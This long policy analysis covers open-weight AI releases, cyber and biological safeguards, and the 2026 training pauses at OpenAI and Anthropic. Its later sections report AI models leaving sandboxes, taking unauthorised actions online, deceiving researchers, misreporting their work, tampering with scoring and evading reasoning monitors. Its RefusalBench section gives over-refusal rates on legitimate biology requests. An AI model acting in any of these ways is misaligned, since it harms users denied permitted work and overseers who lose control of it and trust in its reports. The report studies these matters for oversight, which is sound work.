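The example treats all systems as equally important, which understates the case for narrow access if the chosen few maintain software that millions of people use. It also stops when attackers catch up, although repairs continue. If each policy kept its own pace from that point, the average exposure across all systems would be 1.7 months under narrow access and 0.9 months under wide access. The difference disappears if the newly published open-weight model lets every defender repair at the faster rate. Many defenders could not run the model themselves. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's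 suggested set-up needs at least 64 AI chips, so a small hospital would have to rent access or rely on a security company.

A published fix can end a head start early because attackers can use it to locate the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who works this way doesn't need a model that can discover the flaw. Users are safer when the delay between publishing a fix and installing it is short, and keeping a stronger model away from attackers doesn't shorten that delay.

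### Restricting open releases

Governments could try to lengthen the head start by preventing comparable open-weight models from appearing. The United States has limited power to do this because most of the leading open-weight models come from China. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

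Many of those involved had money at stake. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta opposed restrictions, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models. OpenAI signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models. At the same time, it privately lobbied to restrict the Chinese ones that undercut its prices, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

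A ban on using Chinese models would mostly restrict legitimate users, such as American hospitals and incident responders, because criminals with a copy would ignore it. Pressure on cloud companies is more promising, because attackers who can't afford the hardware for the largest models have to rent it, and a host can monitor its customers or turn them away. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

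Washington has more power over American developers. It could require them to get a licence before publishing a dangerous model. But *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that courts might treat weights as protected speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models has reportedly not covered open ones so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

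A developer can also give defenders a short head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced a two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights and gave selected security partners access first. At the rates in the example, defenders could repair about a tenth of the systems in two weeks under narrow access and about a fifth under wide access. That is a modest gain with little downside for the public. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release.

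### Slowing rivals through chip controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and has changed the rules several times. Developers need these chips to train large models and to run them for customers. Chip controls are attractive in principle because they could lengthen the lag without denying access to any defender. If a shortage of chips stretched the lag from four months to seven, then under narrow access, defenders in the example would repair 80% of systems instead of 60%.

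Their effect on the lag is hard to determine, because nobody can observe how quickly Chinese developers would have caught up without them. Epoch's data suggest that catching up takes much less computation than leading. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training computation. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but the estimated gap is so large that it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion.

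*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own description of the model, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. Reusing that base also made GLM-5.3 cheaper to build than a new model. Further training still needs chips, but a limit on training new base models would not have covered it.

Copying is another way to save computation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at building exploits. That explanation would make sense if the accusation is true. Fable passed most security questions to an older model, so anyone copying Fable would have collected few of its best answers on the subject. In that case, the filters that frustrated defenders would also have slowed a rival. Chip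 controls don't prevent this kind of copying, and they don't apply to American developers who publish weights.

### The case for wide release

Saxe sees the short lag as a reason to release more. Attackers can take an open-weight model that is only months behind, remove its safety training and train it further for attack, so he thinks restricting closed models mainly handicaps defenders. Stopping the spread would require the United States and China to cooperate, which he does not expect. He would rather use the available time to fix the ordinary weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, such as exposed administration pages, accounts without two-factor authentication and software with known flaws.

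That advice is sound under almost any estimate of the lag. Closing an exposed page doesn't require a frontier model, and it can protect a hospital even from an attack that uses an undiscovered flaw. AISI's report supports this advice, citing official British guidance to invest in basic security. If nobody does this work while a restriction is in place, the restriction only postpones the harm.

Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He imagines liberal democracies running 80% of their AI on models that are under indirect Chinese control and execute commands on their servers. He considers this much more dangerous than attackers gaining somewhat better tools. But avoiding that outcome doesn't require a frontier release. An American open-weight model that matched the best Chinese one, and was no better at attack, could replace it while giving attackers little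 new. By Raschka's figures, Amazon could publish a model nearly three months more advanced than Ergo without passing Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The case for restriction

The best argument for holding back an open release is that nobody can undo it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer ban a user or withdraw the model. Waiting keeps the option to publish later, so it can be worthwhile even when release seems more likely to help than to harm, provided the developer or outside testers will learn something in the meantime.

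Safeguards trained into the weights hardly impeded AISI's tests of recent open-weight models, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting exploits and network attacks. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in a real automated attack on Taiwan's government. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

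For cyber attacks, though, the harm from releasing an open-weight model should shrink with time, because defenders keep getting better models that they can use to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. Systems that nobody updates remain at risk. This is a stronger argument for delaying the release of models with strong exploit-building abilities by some months than for banning it permanently, and the delay helps most if people use it to repair old systems.

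### Gains after release

An open-weight model can become more dangerous after its release even if its developer never updates it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collect examples of extra computation substituting for a better model. One technique raised a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series to the level of OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Better software around a model has a similar effect, as AISLE showed in its work on FreeBSD with cheap models.

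Low prices make extra computation practical. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro got less far in each. Extra computation does not always help, however. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step, then stalled with much of its allowance unused.

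Closed models benefit from the same techniques, so the gap between the best closed and open models will not necessarily close. But the head start ends once an attacker can reach the ability the restricted model had, and better tools make that happen sooner. If these tools add the equivalent of two months of progress, a seven-month head start shrinks to five, and the share of systems repaired under narrow access in the example falls from 80% to 69%. Testing an open-weight model only on its release day is therefore likely to overestimate the head start.

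### Locking abilities inside open weights

Some researchers want to publish a model's weights while keeping certain abilities locked. The simplest method is to train the model to use an ability only when the request contains a password. This fails because anyone with the weights can train the model further, and a few examples are enough to restore the ability without the password.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to lock some of a model's abilities using the arrangement of its weights. The key is a secret list of parts of the network to swap with one another, covering about 5% of its parameters. The published model works normally without the key, and a user who has the key can make the swaps to unlock additional abilities.

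The training has two stages. First, the model learns from public text in both arrangements, but the movable parameters learn only from the arrangement that uses the key. The public arrangement therefore learns to rely on the other 95%. In the second stage, the researchers freeze that 95% and train the movable parameters $\theta_S$ on the private material, minimising

$$L(\theta_S) = L_{\text{private}}(\theta_S) + \beta D(\theta_S)$$

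Here $L_{\text{private}}$ is the keyed model's error on the private material, $D$ measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted, and $\beta$ sets the weight on that drift. The penalty discourages changes that would damage the public model or leak the private ability into it.

The method worked on harmless substitutes for dangerous abilities. In one test, the keyed model learned Spanish while the public model did not improve. In another, the keyed model recalled all 400 invented biographies and the public model recalled none. El Feghali and colleagues report that the lock resists attempts to extract the abilities by further training. The first stage can add as little as 5% to the computation for ordinary training.

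Their largest model has 650 million parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, more than a thousand times as many. The lock also has to be present from the start of training, so it can't protect models that already exist. A key is also harder to manage than an account with a closed provider, because if a defender's key leaks, the developer can't cancel it on copies people have already downloaded.

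Cyber skills may be especially hard to restrict. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected. A developer could require a key to access what a model learned from exploit training, but the published model could still have learned much of the same skill from ordinary coding tasks.

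## Biological safeguards and slow defences

A head start helps defenders only if they can finish a defence before the head start ends. A maintainer can write a software fix in a day and let everyone download it, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections. Conclusions from cybersecurity may therefore not hold in biology, where defence is slower and a successful attack could kill many people.

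### From a new threat to a protected person

| Stage | Software flaw | New disease |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem | Defenders can search their own code before anyone attacks | Defenders often learn of the disease only when people fall ill |
| Designing a defence | Hours to weeks | Days to years |
| Testing it | Automated tests and a maintainer's review | Trials with thousands of volunteers over months or years |
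| Making copies | Immediate and almost free | Factories, raw materials and quality checks |
| Reaching people | A download, which many users put off | Transport, trained staff and willing patients |
| Recovering if it comes too late | Restoring systems from backups, though stolen data stays stolen | Treating the sick while the disease may still be spreading |

In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome, so an AI model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a few days. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

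Software repair is often slow too, as the backlog under Project Glasswing shows. But paying more maintainers could clear much of it, whereas money can't shorten the weeks a vaccine takes to produce immunity.

The invented example used earlier for head starts can include this delay. Let $L$ be the number of months before a defence protects anyone. If the head start $T$ is longer than $L$, the share of people protected before attackers catch up is

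$$R = 1 - 2^{-(T-L)/h}$$

and otherwise it is zero. For software, $L$ is close to zero. If it is 11 months, a head start of four or seven months protects nobody, whether few defenders have the model or many. With a 14-month head start, and the same halving times $h$ as before, narrow access protects 50% and wide access 75%.

Wide access is therefore less valuable in biology while the head start is short. Denying vaccine developers a model's help with design reduces protection in an emergency only a little, but an attacker who gets that help might cause an epidemic. Helping many defenders is a much weaker reason to tolerate some help to rare attackers when one successful attack could be catastrophic.

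However, a restriction that lasts only a few months gives defenders too little time. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by three to seven months, as they do in general and cyber skills, restricting closed models alone would delay attackers for less time than it took to authorise Moderna's vaccine. Open-weight developers therefore have a reason to withhold dangerous biological skills as well.

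The example also assumes that attackers can strike as soon as they have a suitable model. In biology they still have to do difficult laboratory work, so the case for restriction depends partly on how much a model helps with that work.

### The thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, covers existing weapons. According to a summary by the AI security company NeuralTrust, a model reaches it when it can meaningfully help people with a basic technical background make or obtain such a weapon. The second, CB-2, covers new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes it as the point at which a well-resourced team could use a model in place of the extremely specialised expertise it would otherwise need.

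In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It made the same judgement about Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic gives models at CB-1 its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers against misuse and stronger security against theft of the model. It has used these protections since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs.

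In the system card for Mythos 5 and its public version, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that the judgement on CB-2 was "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for previous models. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic had recently reworded the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new text requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best expert. Under the old wording, "not reached" would have been harder to reconcile with the finding that Mythos 5 would significantly help capable attackers.

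The tests may also be falling behind the models. As far as MCNAIR could tell, Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 was from May, but the company released Mythos 5.1 in September.

OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since July 2025. This level, roughly equivalent to CB-1, means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. When OpenAI first applied it, the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution. Neither label therefore measures how many more people could build a weapon.

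### A laboratory trial with novices

CB-1 and High both concern people with little expertise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps such people in a real laboratory. The study gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

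The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes values below 1, which would mean that AI is a hindrance. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. Participants with AI also tended to get further. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

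The trial doesn't show that present models are safe. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rate they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models it tested are more than a year old, and many participants may have used them poorly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The trial also didn't test skilled teams, which are the main concern behind CB-2.

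The study doesn't show that the models are dangerous either. The results are compatible with no benefit at all, and participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory without having to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. People who had AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

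Automation could weaken that obstacle. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to have Claude control robots in a new laboratory near San Francisco. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimate may not apply once people can connect models to such tools. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, so developers must still judge current models mostly by other tests.

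### What the classifiers block

When Fable 5 launched in June, its classifiers sent almost all biology questions to an older model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while the company improved the classifiers. Programmers got Fable 5 sooner as a result, but biologists could rarely use it for biology.

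On 7 August, Anthropic announced that retrained classifiers had cut these switches to an older model by about 85% in its tests. Patients could more easily ask about laboratory results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. But the classifiers still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% figure covers biology questions of every kind, so it could be accurate even if working biologists noticed little improvement.

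Part of the difficulty is that much of biology is dual-use. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests also triggered the safeguards, sometimes stopping a session partway through a task.

The most detailed figures on over-refusal come from *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence. *RefusalBench* tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differed in how dangerous the protein's source was. Each model received every request five times through ordinary access, and other AI models classified the answers. The table compares refusals for ordinary human proteins with refusals for proteins from the most sensitive group.

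| Model | Ordinary human proteins | Most sensitive group |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Anthropic's refusals of harmless requests more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the change did not improve detection of dangerous requests. But Opus 4.6 already refused every request in the sensitive group, so their test could not have shown an improvement. The test also left out disguised requests, which a stricter filter might catch.

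The results for Grok 4.20 show that a model can refuse most sensitive requests without refusing much ordinary work. Grok also refused all 15 requests in a separate set of plainly harmful ones. These results don't show whether it would do as well against someone trying to trick it.

Refusing the whole sensitive group is not clearly the right goal, because Weidener and colleagues gave those requests a legitimate research purpose. One sample request is for a protein that would attach to a toxin. Many drugs work by attaching to a harmful protein and disabling it, so refusing this request could hinder someone looking for an antidote. Some of the refusals scored as correct in the test may therefore be mistakes that would affect people working on defences.

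Weidener and colleagues point out that research software often uses a model to direct a chain of specialised tools, and that a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. They cite another study in which three of six frontier models refused every protein-design task.

### How much research the safeguards delay

These figures measure how often models refuse biologists' requests, not how long refusals delay treatments. There seems to be no published estimate of that delay, and no documented case of a model's safeguards delaying a vaccine. The evidence on the safeguards' drawbacks consists mainly of refusal rates, complaints and developers' claims about what their models can do.

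Anthropic says that researchers using Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug discovery about tenfold (HLTH, 2026). Deutscher reports the company's claim that half of the 12 molecules Mythos 5.1 designed in one test were successful, compared with a usual rate of 10% to 15%. Twelve molecules is a small sample, and specialised tools can also do well. Weidener and colleagues cite one with reported success rates from 10% to 100%, depending on the target. A biologist whom Fable 5 refuses to help may therefore still have good alternatives for designing molecules.

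Speeding up some stages tenfold would shorten the whole process by much less. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop and a model makes two years of that work ten times faster. Those two years become about ten weeks, and the total falls to 10.2 years, a saving of 15%. Waiting three months for access to the model would delay the drug by at most three months, while never getting access could delay it by the full 1.8 years. Either delay would matter for a drug that saves many lives.

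Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, written by an anonymous biologist, argues that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence of its models' competence, and that this invites governments to impose harsh rules on the whole field. If every developer had to copy Fable 5's launch safeguards, students and patients would lose help along with researchers. Anthropic's August changes answer much of the complaint about everyday questions, but they don't address the worry about regulation or help professional researchers. Moderna could design its vaccine quickly in 2020 because scientists had already spent years working on related viruses and the vaccine technology. Safeguards that delay such research now could slow the response to a future emergency.

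Disease surveillance is a better candidate for early exemptions than work on dangerous pathogens. If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier lets the response begin with a quarter as many cases. This benefit doesn't require building a factory first, and much of the work is analysing reports and test results without learning how to make anything dangerous.

OpenAI has begun to support this kind of work. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme gives vetted developers and government partners free use of a life-sciences model for early warning, diagnostics and vaccines. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage" defenders. The announcement describes what OpenAI hopes its partners will build, so it isn't evidence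 that they have detected an outbreak sooner.

### Vetted access for biologists

OpenAI offers several routes to using its models for biology. Its life-sciences model, described in *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, is trained not to refuse advanced biology questions, and OpenAI relies mainly on vetting its users. Organisations can also apply to use the general models for biology. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks them for information about themselves and their planned uses. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. That programme is for selected institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. In cybersecurity, by contrast, individuals can get some extra access by proving their identity.

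Anthropic was slower to admit biologists. A few selected researchers had Mythos 5 in June, but Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in a wider access programme only on 27 August, eleven weeks after the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic set up the programme with the US government and in September still expected to open enrolment "soon". Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now lists vetted life scientists among that model's users, but the announcements don't give the number of applicants or how long they waited.

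Credentials may work less well in biology than in cybersecurity, because a dangerous user may be a real scientist with a laboratory. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic found between late 2025 and mid-2026. In one, a user linked to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. After Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models.

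The article's title overstates the evidence. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said that users rarely ask a model to build a weapon, and the company did not name the scientists because exposure might harm legitimate research. An identity check would not have shown whether their work was defensive. A developer would need to know what each project was for and who supervised it, for example through an institution's biosafety committee. A small public-health laboratory without such a committee would struggle to qualify, even if it was the first to see a new disease.

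## Pausing training and withholding models

If a model exceeds its instructions during training or testing, its developer can stop the training, or finish the model and withhold it. Vetting users does not address this problem. Both options give up capability and speed for more control over the model's behaviour, and OpenAI used both in 2026.

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scorer rewards successful attempts. Each task comes in an "environment", which includes the scorer and the tools the model may use. Models practise running code and using networks at this stage, so they can do damage before anyone outside the company has used them.

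### The pauses of 2026

| What stopped | How long | Why | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra's cyber skill | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The same | New safety and security requirements |
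| Anthropic's outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Some weeks in August at most | Claude models had entered real systems during tests | A classifier that blocks escape attempts, and rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | The same | A similar classifier, with manual review of some environments |
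| OpenAI's RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access | Offline environments and repairs |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | The model exceeded its authorisation and reported its work poorly | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November |

The August pauses were partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was paused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that some small experimental runs were still on hold after the largest run restarted.

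Anthropic's pauses followed three incidents it disclosed on 30 July, in which a misconfigured outside test had given Claude models internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pause.

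Anthropic had also slowed down earlier, with less publicity. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how in April the company froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month. Its staff were producing environments faster than they could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. In a separate security effort that began the same month, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability work and stopped developing most new features.

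The Wall Street Journal and OpenAI describe the same faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled, but only the Journal's account suggests that the model meant to mislead anyone. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays the Journal's report that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), was that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

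### Since October

During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access and restarted training on 1 October. OpenAI published this account on 23 October.

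The day before, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described further weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the repairs. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

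In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first of its released models to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Astra was therefore more capable than the model OpenAI had slowed down for in August.

### What the pauses bought

OpenAI used its August pause to build a monitoring system that it had lacked in July. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which read the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges.

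OpenAI then measured a large improvement in behaviour. It took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach and added "honeypots", tempting targets that an honest agent would leave alone. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reported 48% for Sol and again zero for Astra. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into disallowed cyber work, compared with 59% for Sol.

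The comparison is between two models, so it can't isolate what the pause contributed. OpenAI credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the model before RL began. A score of zero also doesn't rule out attempts. If OpenAI ran 100 tests and saw none, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, 36 agents would make an attempt in a group of 1,200, the number involved in July.

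OpenAI released Astra after outside testers said they could not determine whether it was safe, according to a podcast transcript from 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that writes about AI risk. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When the testers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Despite the new security requirements, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access 23 days later. OpenAI contained it, so its August work on monitoring may have been more effective than its work on isolation. Those weeks of isolation work had still left a gap, and OpenAI's own agents found more when it told them to look. After repairing these gaps, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors,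 which leaves open the possibility of routes that are difficult to exploit.

The September pause had one benefit for people outside OpenAI. Its tests exposed a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many web systems use. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in February without realising it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them.

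Anthropic has better evidence that its April freeze was worthwhile. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults, such as scorers that a model could fool, and didn't use them again until they were fixed. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

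This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause the kind of behaviour seen in July. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the freeze prevented, because Anthropic exposed the experimental model to a higher concentration of faults than a normal training run would contain. The freeze also missed some faults because human reviewers had dismissed real problems as false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment as severe as that seen in the summer's incidents.

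Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra has produced the least visible benefit so far. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It also resisted misuse less well until OpenAI adjusted it.

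This result is awkward because poor reporting was one of OpenAI's two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancellation may still have been worthwhile, since the published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, and the cancelled model may have been much worse than either of the models compared. The cancellation kept that model from the public, but the delay does not seem to have produced a better-behaved model than September's.

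Developers can use the failures that prompt a pause to build new tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. It then built new tests from those failures. Without the pause, it would have had the same examples but less time to learn from them.

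### How much progress the pauses cost

The AI Security Institute's February estimate that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, or about 143 days, gives a rough exchange rate. If a developer loses $d$ days and then continues at its old pace, its capability falls short of what it would have been by

$$1 - 2^{-d/143}$$

| Delay | Days | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| September pause | 11 | 5% |
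| Two-week RL pause | 14 | 7% |
| Hold on the largest RL run, counted from 20 July | at most 39 | 17% |
| From the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 to 47 | 8% to 20% |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. They probably also overstate the loss, because other work continued during the August pauses and GPT-6.2 Astra may be more capable than the model it replaced. But they could understate it if progress is faster than the February trend, as the institute found for the newest models. With a doubling time of three months, a two-week delay would mean a 10% loss.

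Permanent controls may delay development more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the amount of hardware is fixed, monitoring takes a sixth of the capacity. Over a year, that is equivalent to losing about two months of computing on the monitored work, compared with 25 days for OpenAI's two training pauses together. Progress doesn't depend only on computing power, and the overhead varies between tasks, but a developer concerned about delay has more reason to object to the monitoring than to the pauses.

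A pause can also delay safety work. OpenAI's researchers need the same models and tools to study dangerous behaviour, so the company moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. When Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations, it also stopped measuring how dangerous its unreleased models were. This is a reasonable trade-off for a few weeks, but a long halt to all work on frontier models would delay the safety research it was meant to allow time for.

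### Why a company might not stop first

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to pause or race. Each values being the sole leader at 100, sharing the lead at 70, trailing at 40 and a catastrophe at zero. A company's payoff is the value of its position multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The numbers are invented, and the two right-hand columns differ only in how dangerous the companies think racing is.

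| Choices | Payoff if they think the risk is high | Payoff if they think it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 63 each (10% risk) | 69 each (1% risk) |
| One races | 50 for the racer, 20 for the other (50% risk) | 95 for the racer, 38 for the other (5% risk) |
| Both race | 28 each (60% risk) | 66 each (6% risk) |

In the low-risk column, each company does better by racing, both when the other does not race (95 rather than 69) and when it does (66 rather than 38). The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race although both would do slightly better if neither did (69 rather than 66).

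In the high-risk column, by contrast, a company that expects its rival to race should race too, since 28 beats 20, but one that expects its rival to pause should also pause, since 63 beats 50. Pausing is the better choice if the company thinks the chance of its rival pausing is above about 38%. This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is stable once each side expects it.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that a country that assumes its rival will race can bring the race about. He also concedes that a player who doesn't believe in the risk will race regardless, and wouldn't want an agreement even if one were available. Among companies, one such player is enough to prevent the better outcome, in which nobody races.

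In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

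Carlsmith calls pausing only when ahead "burning a lead". It avoids handing the market to a less careful company, but the pause can last only as long as the lead, and companies of similar strength have very little lead. The weakness of Anthropic's old promise was that a rival that didn't fear catastrophe could have used it to get ahead, although one that did could have relied on it and paused as well.

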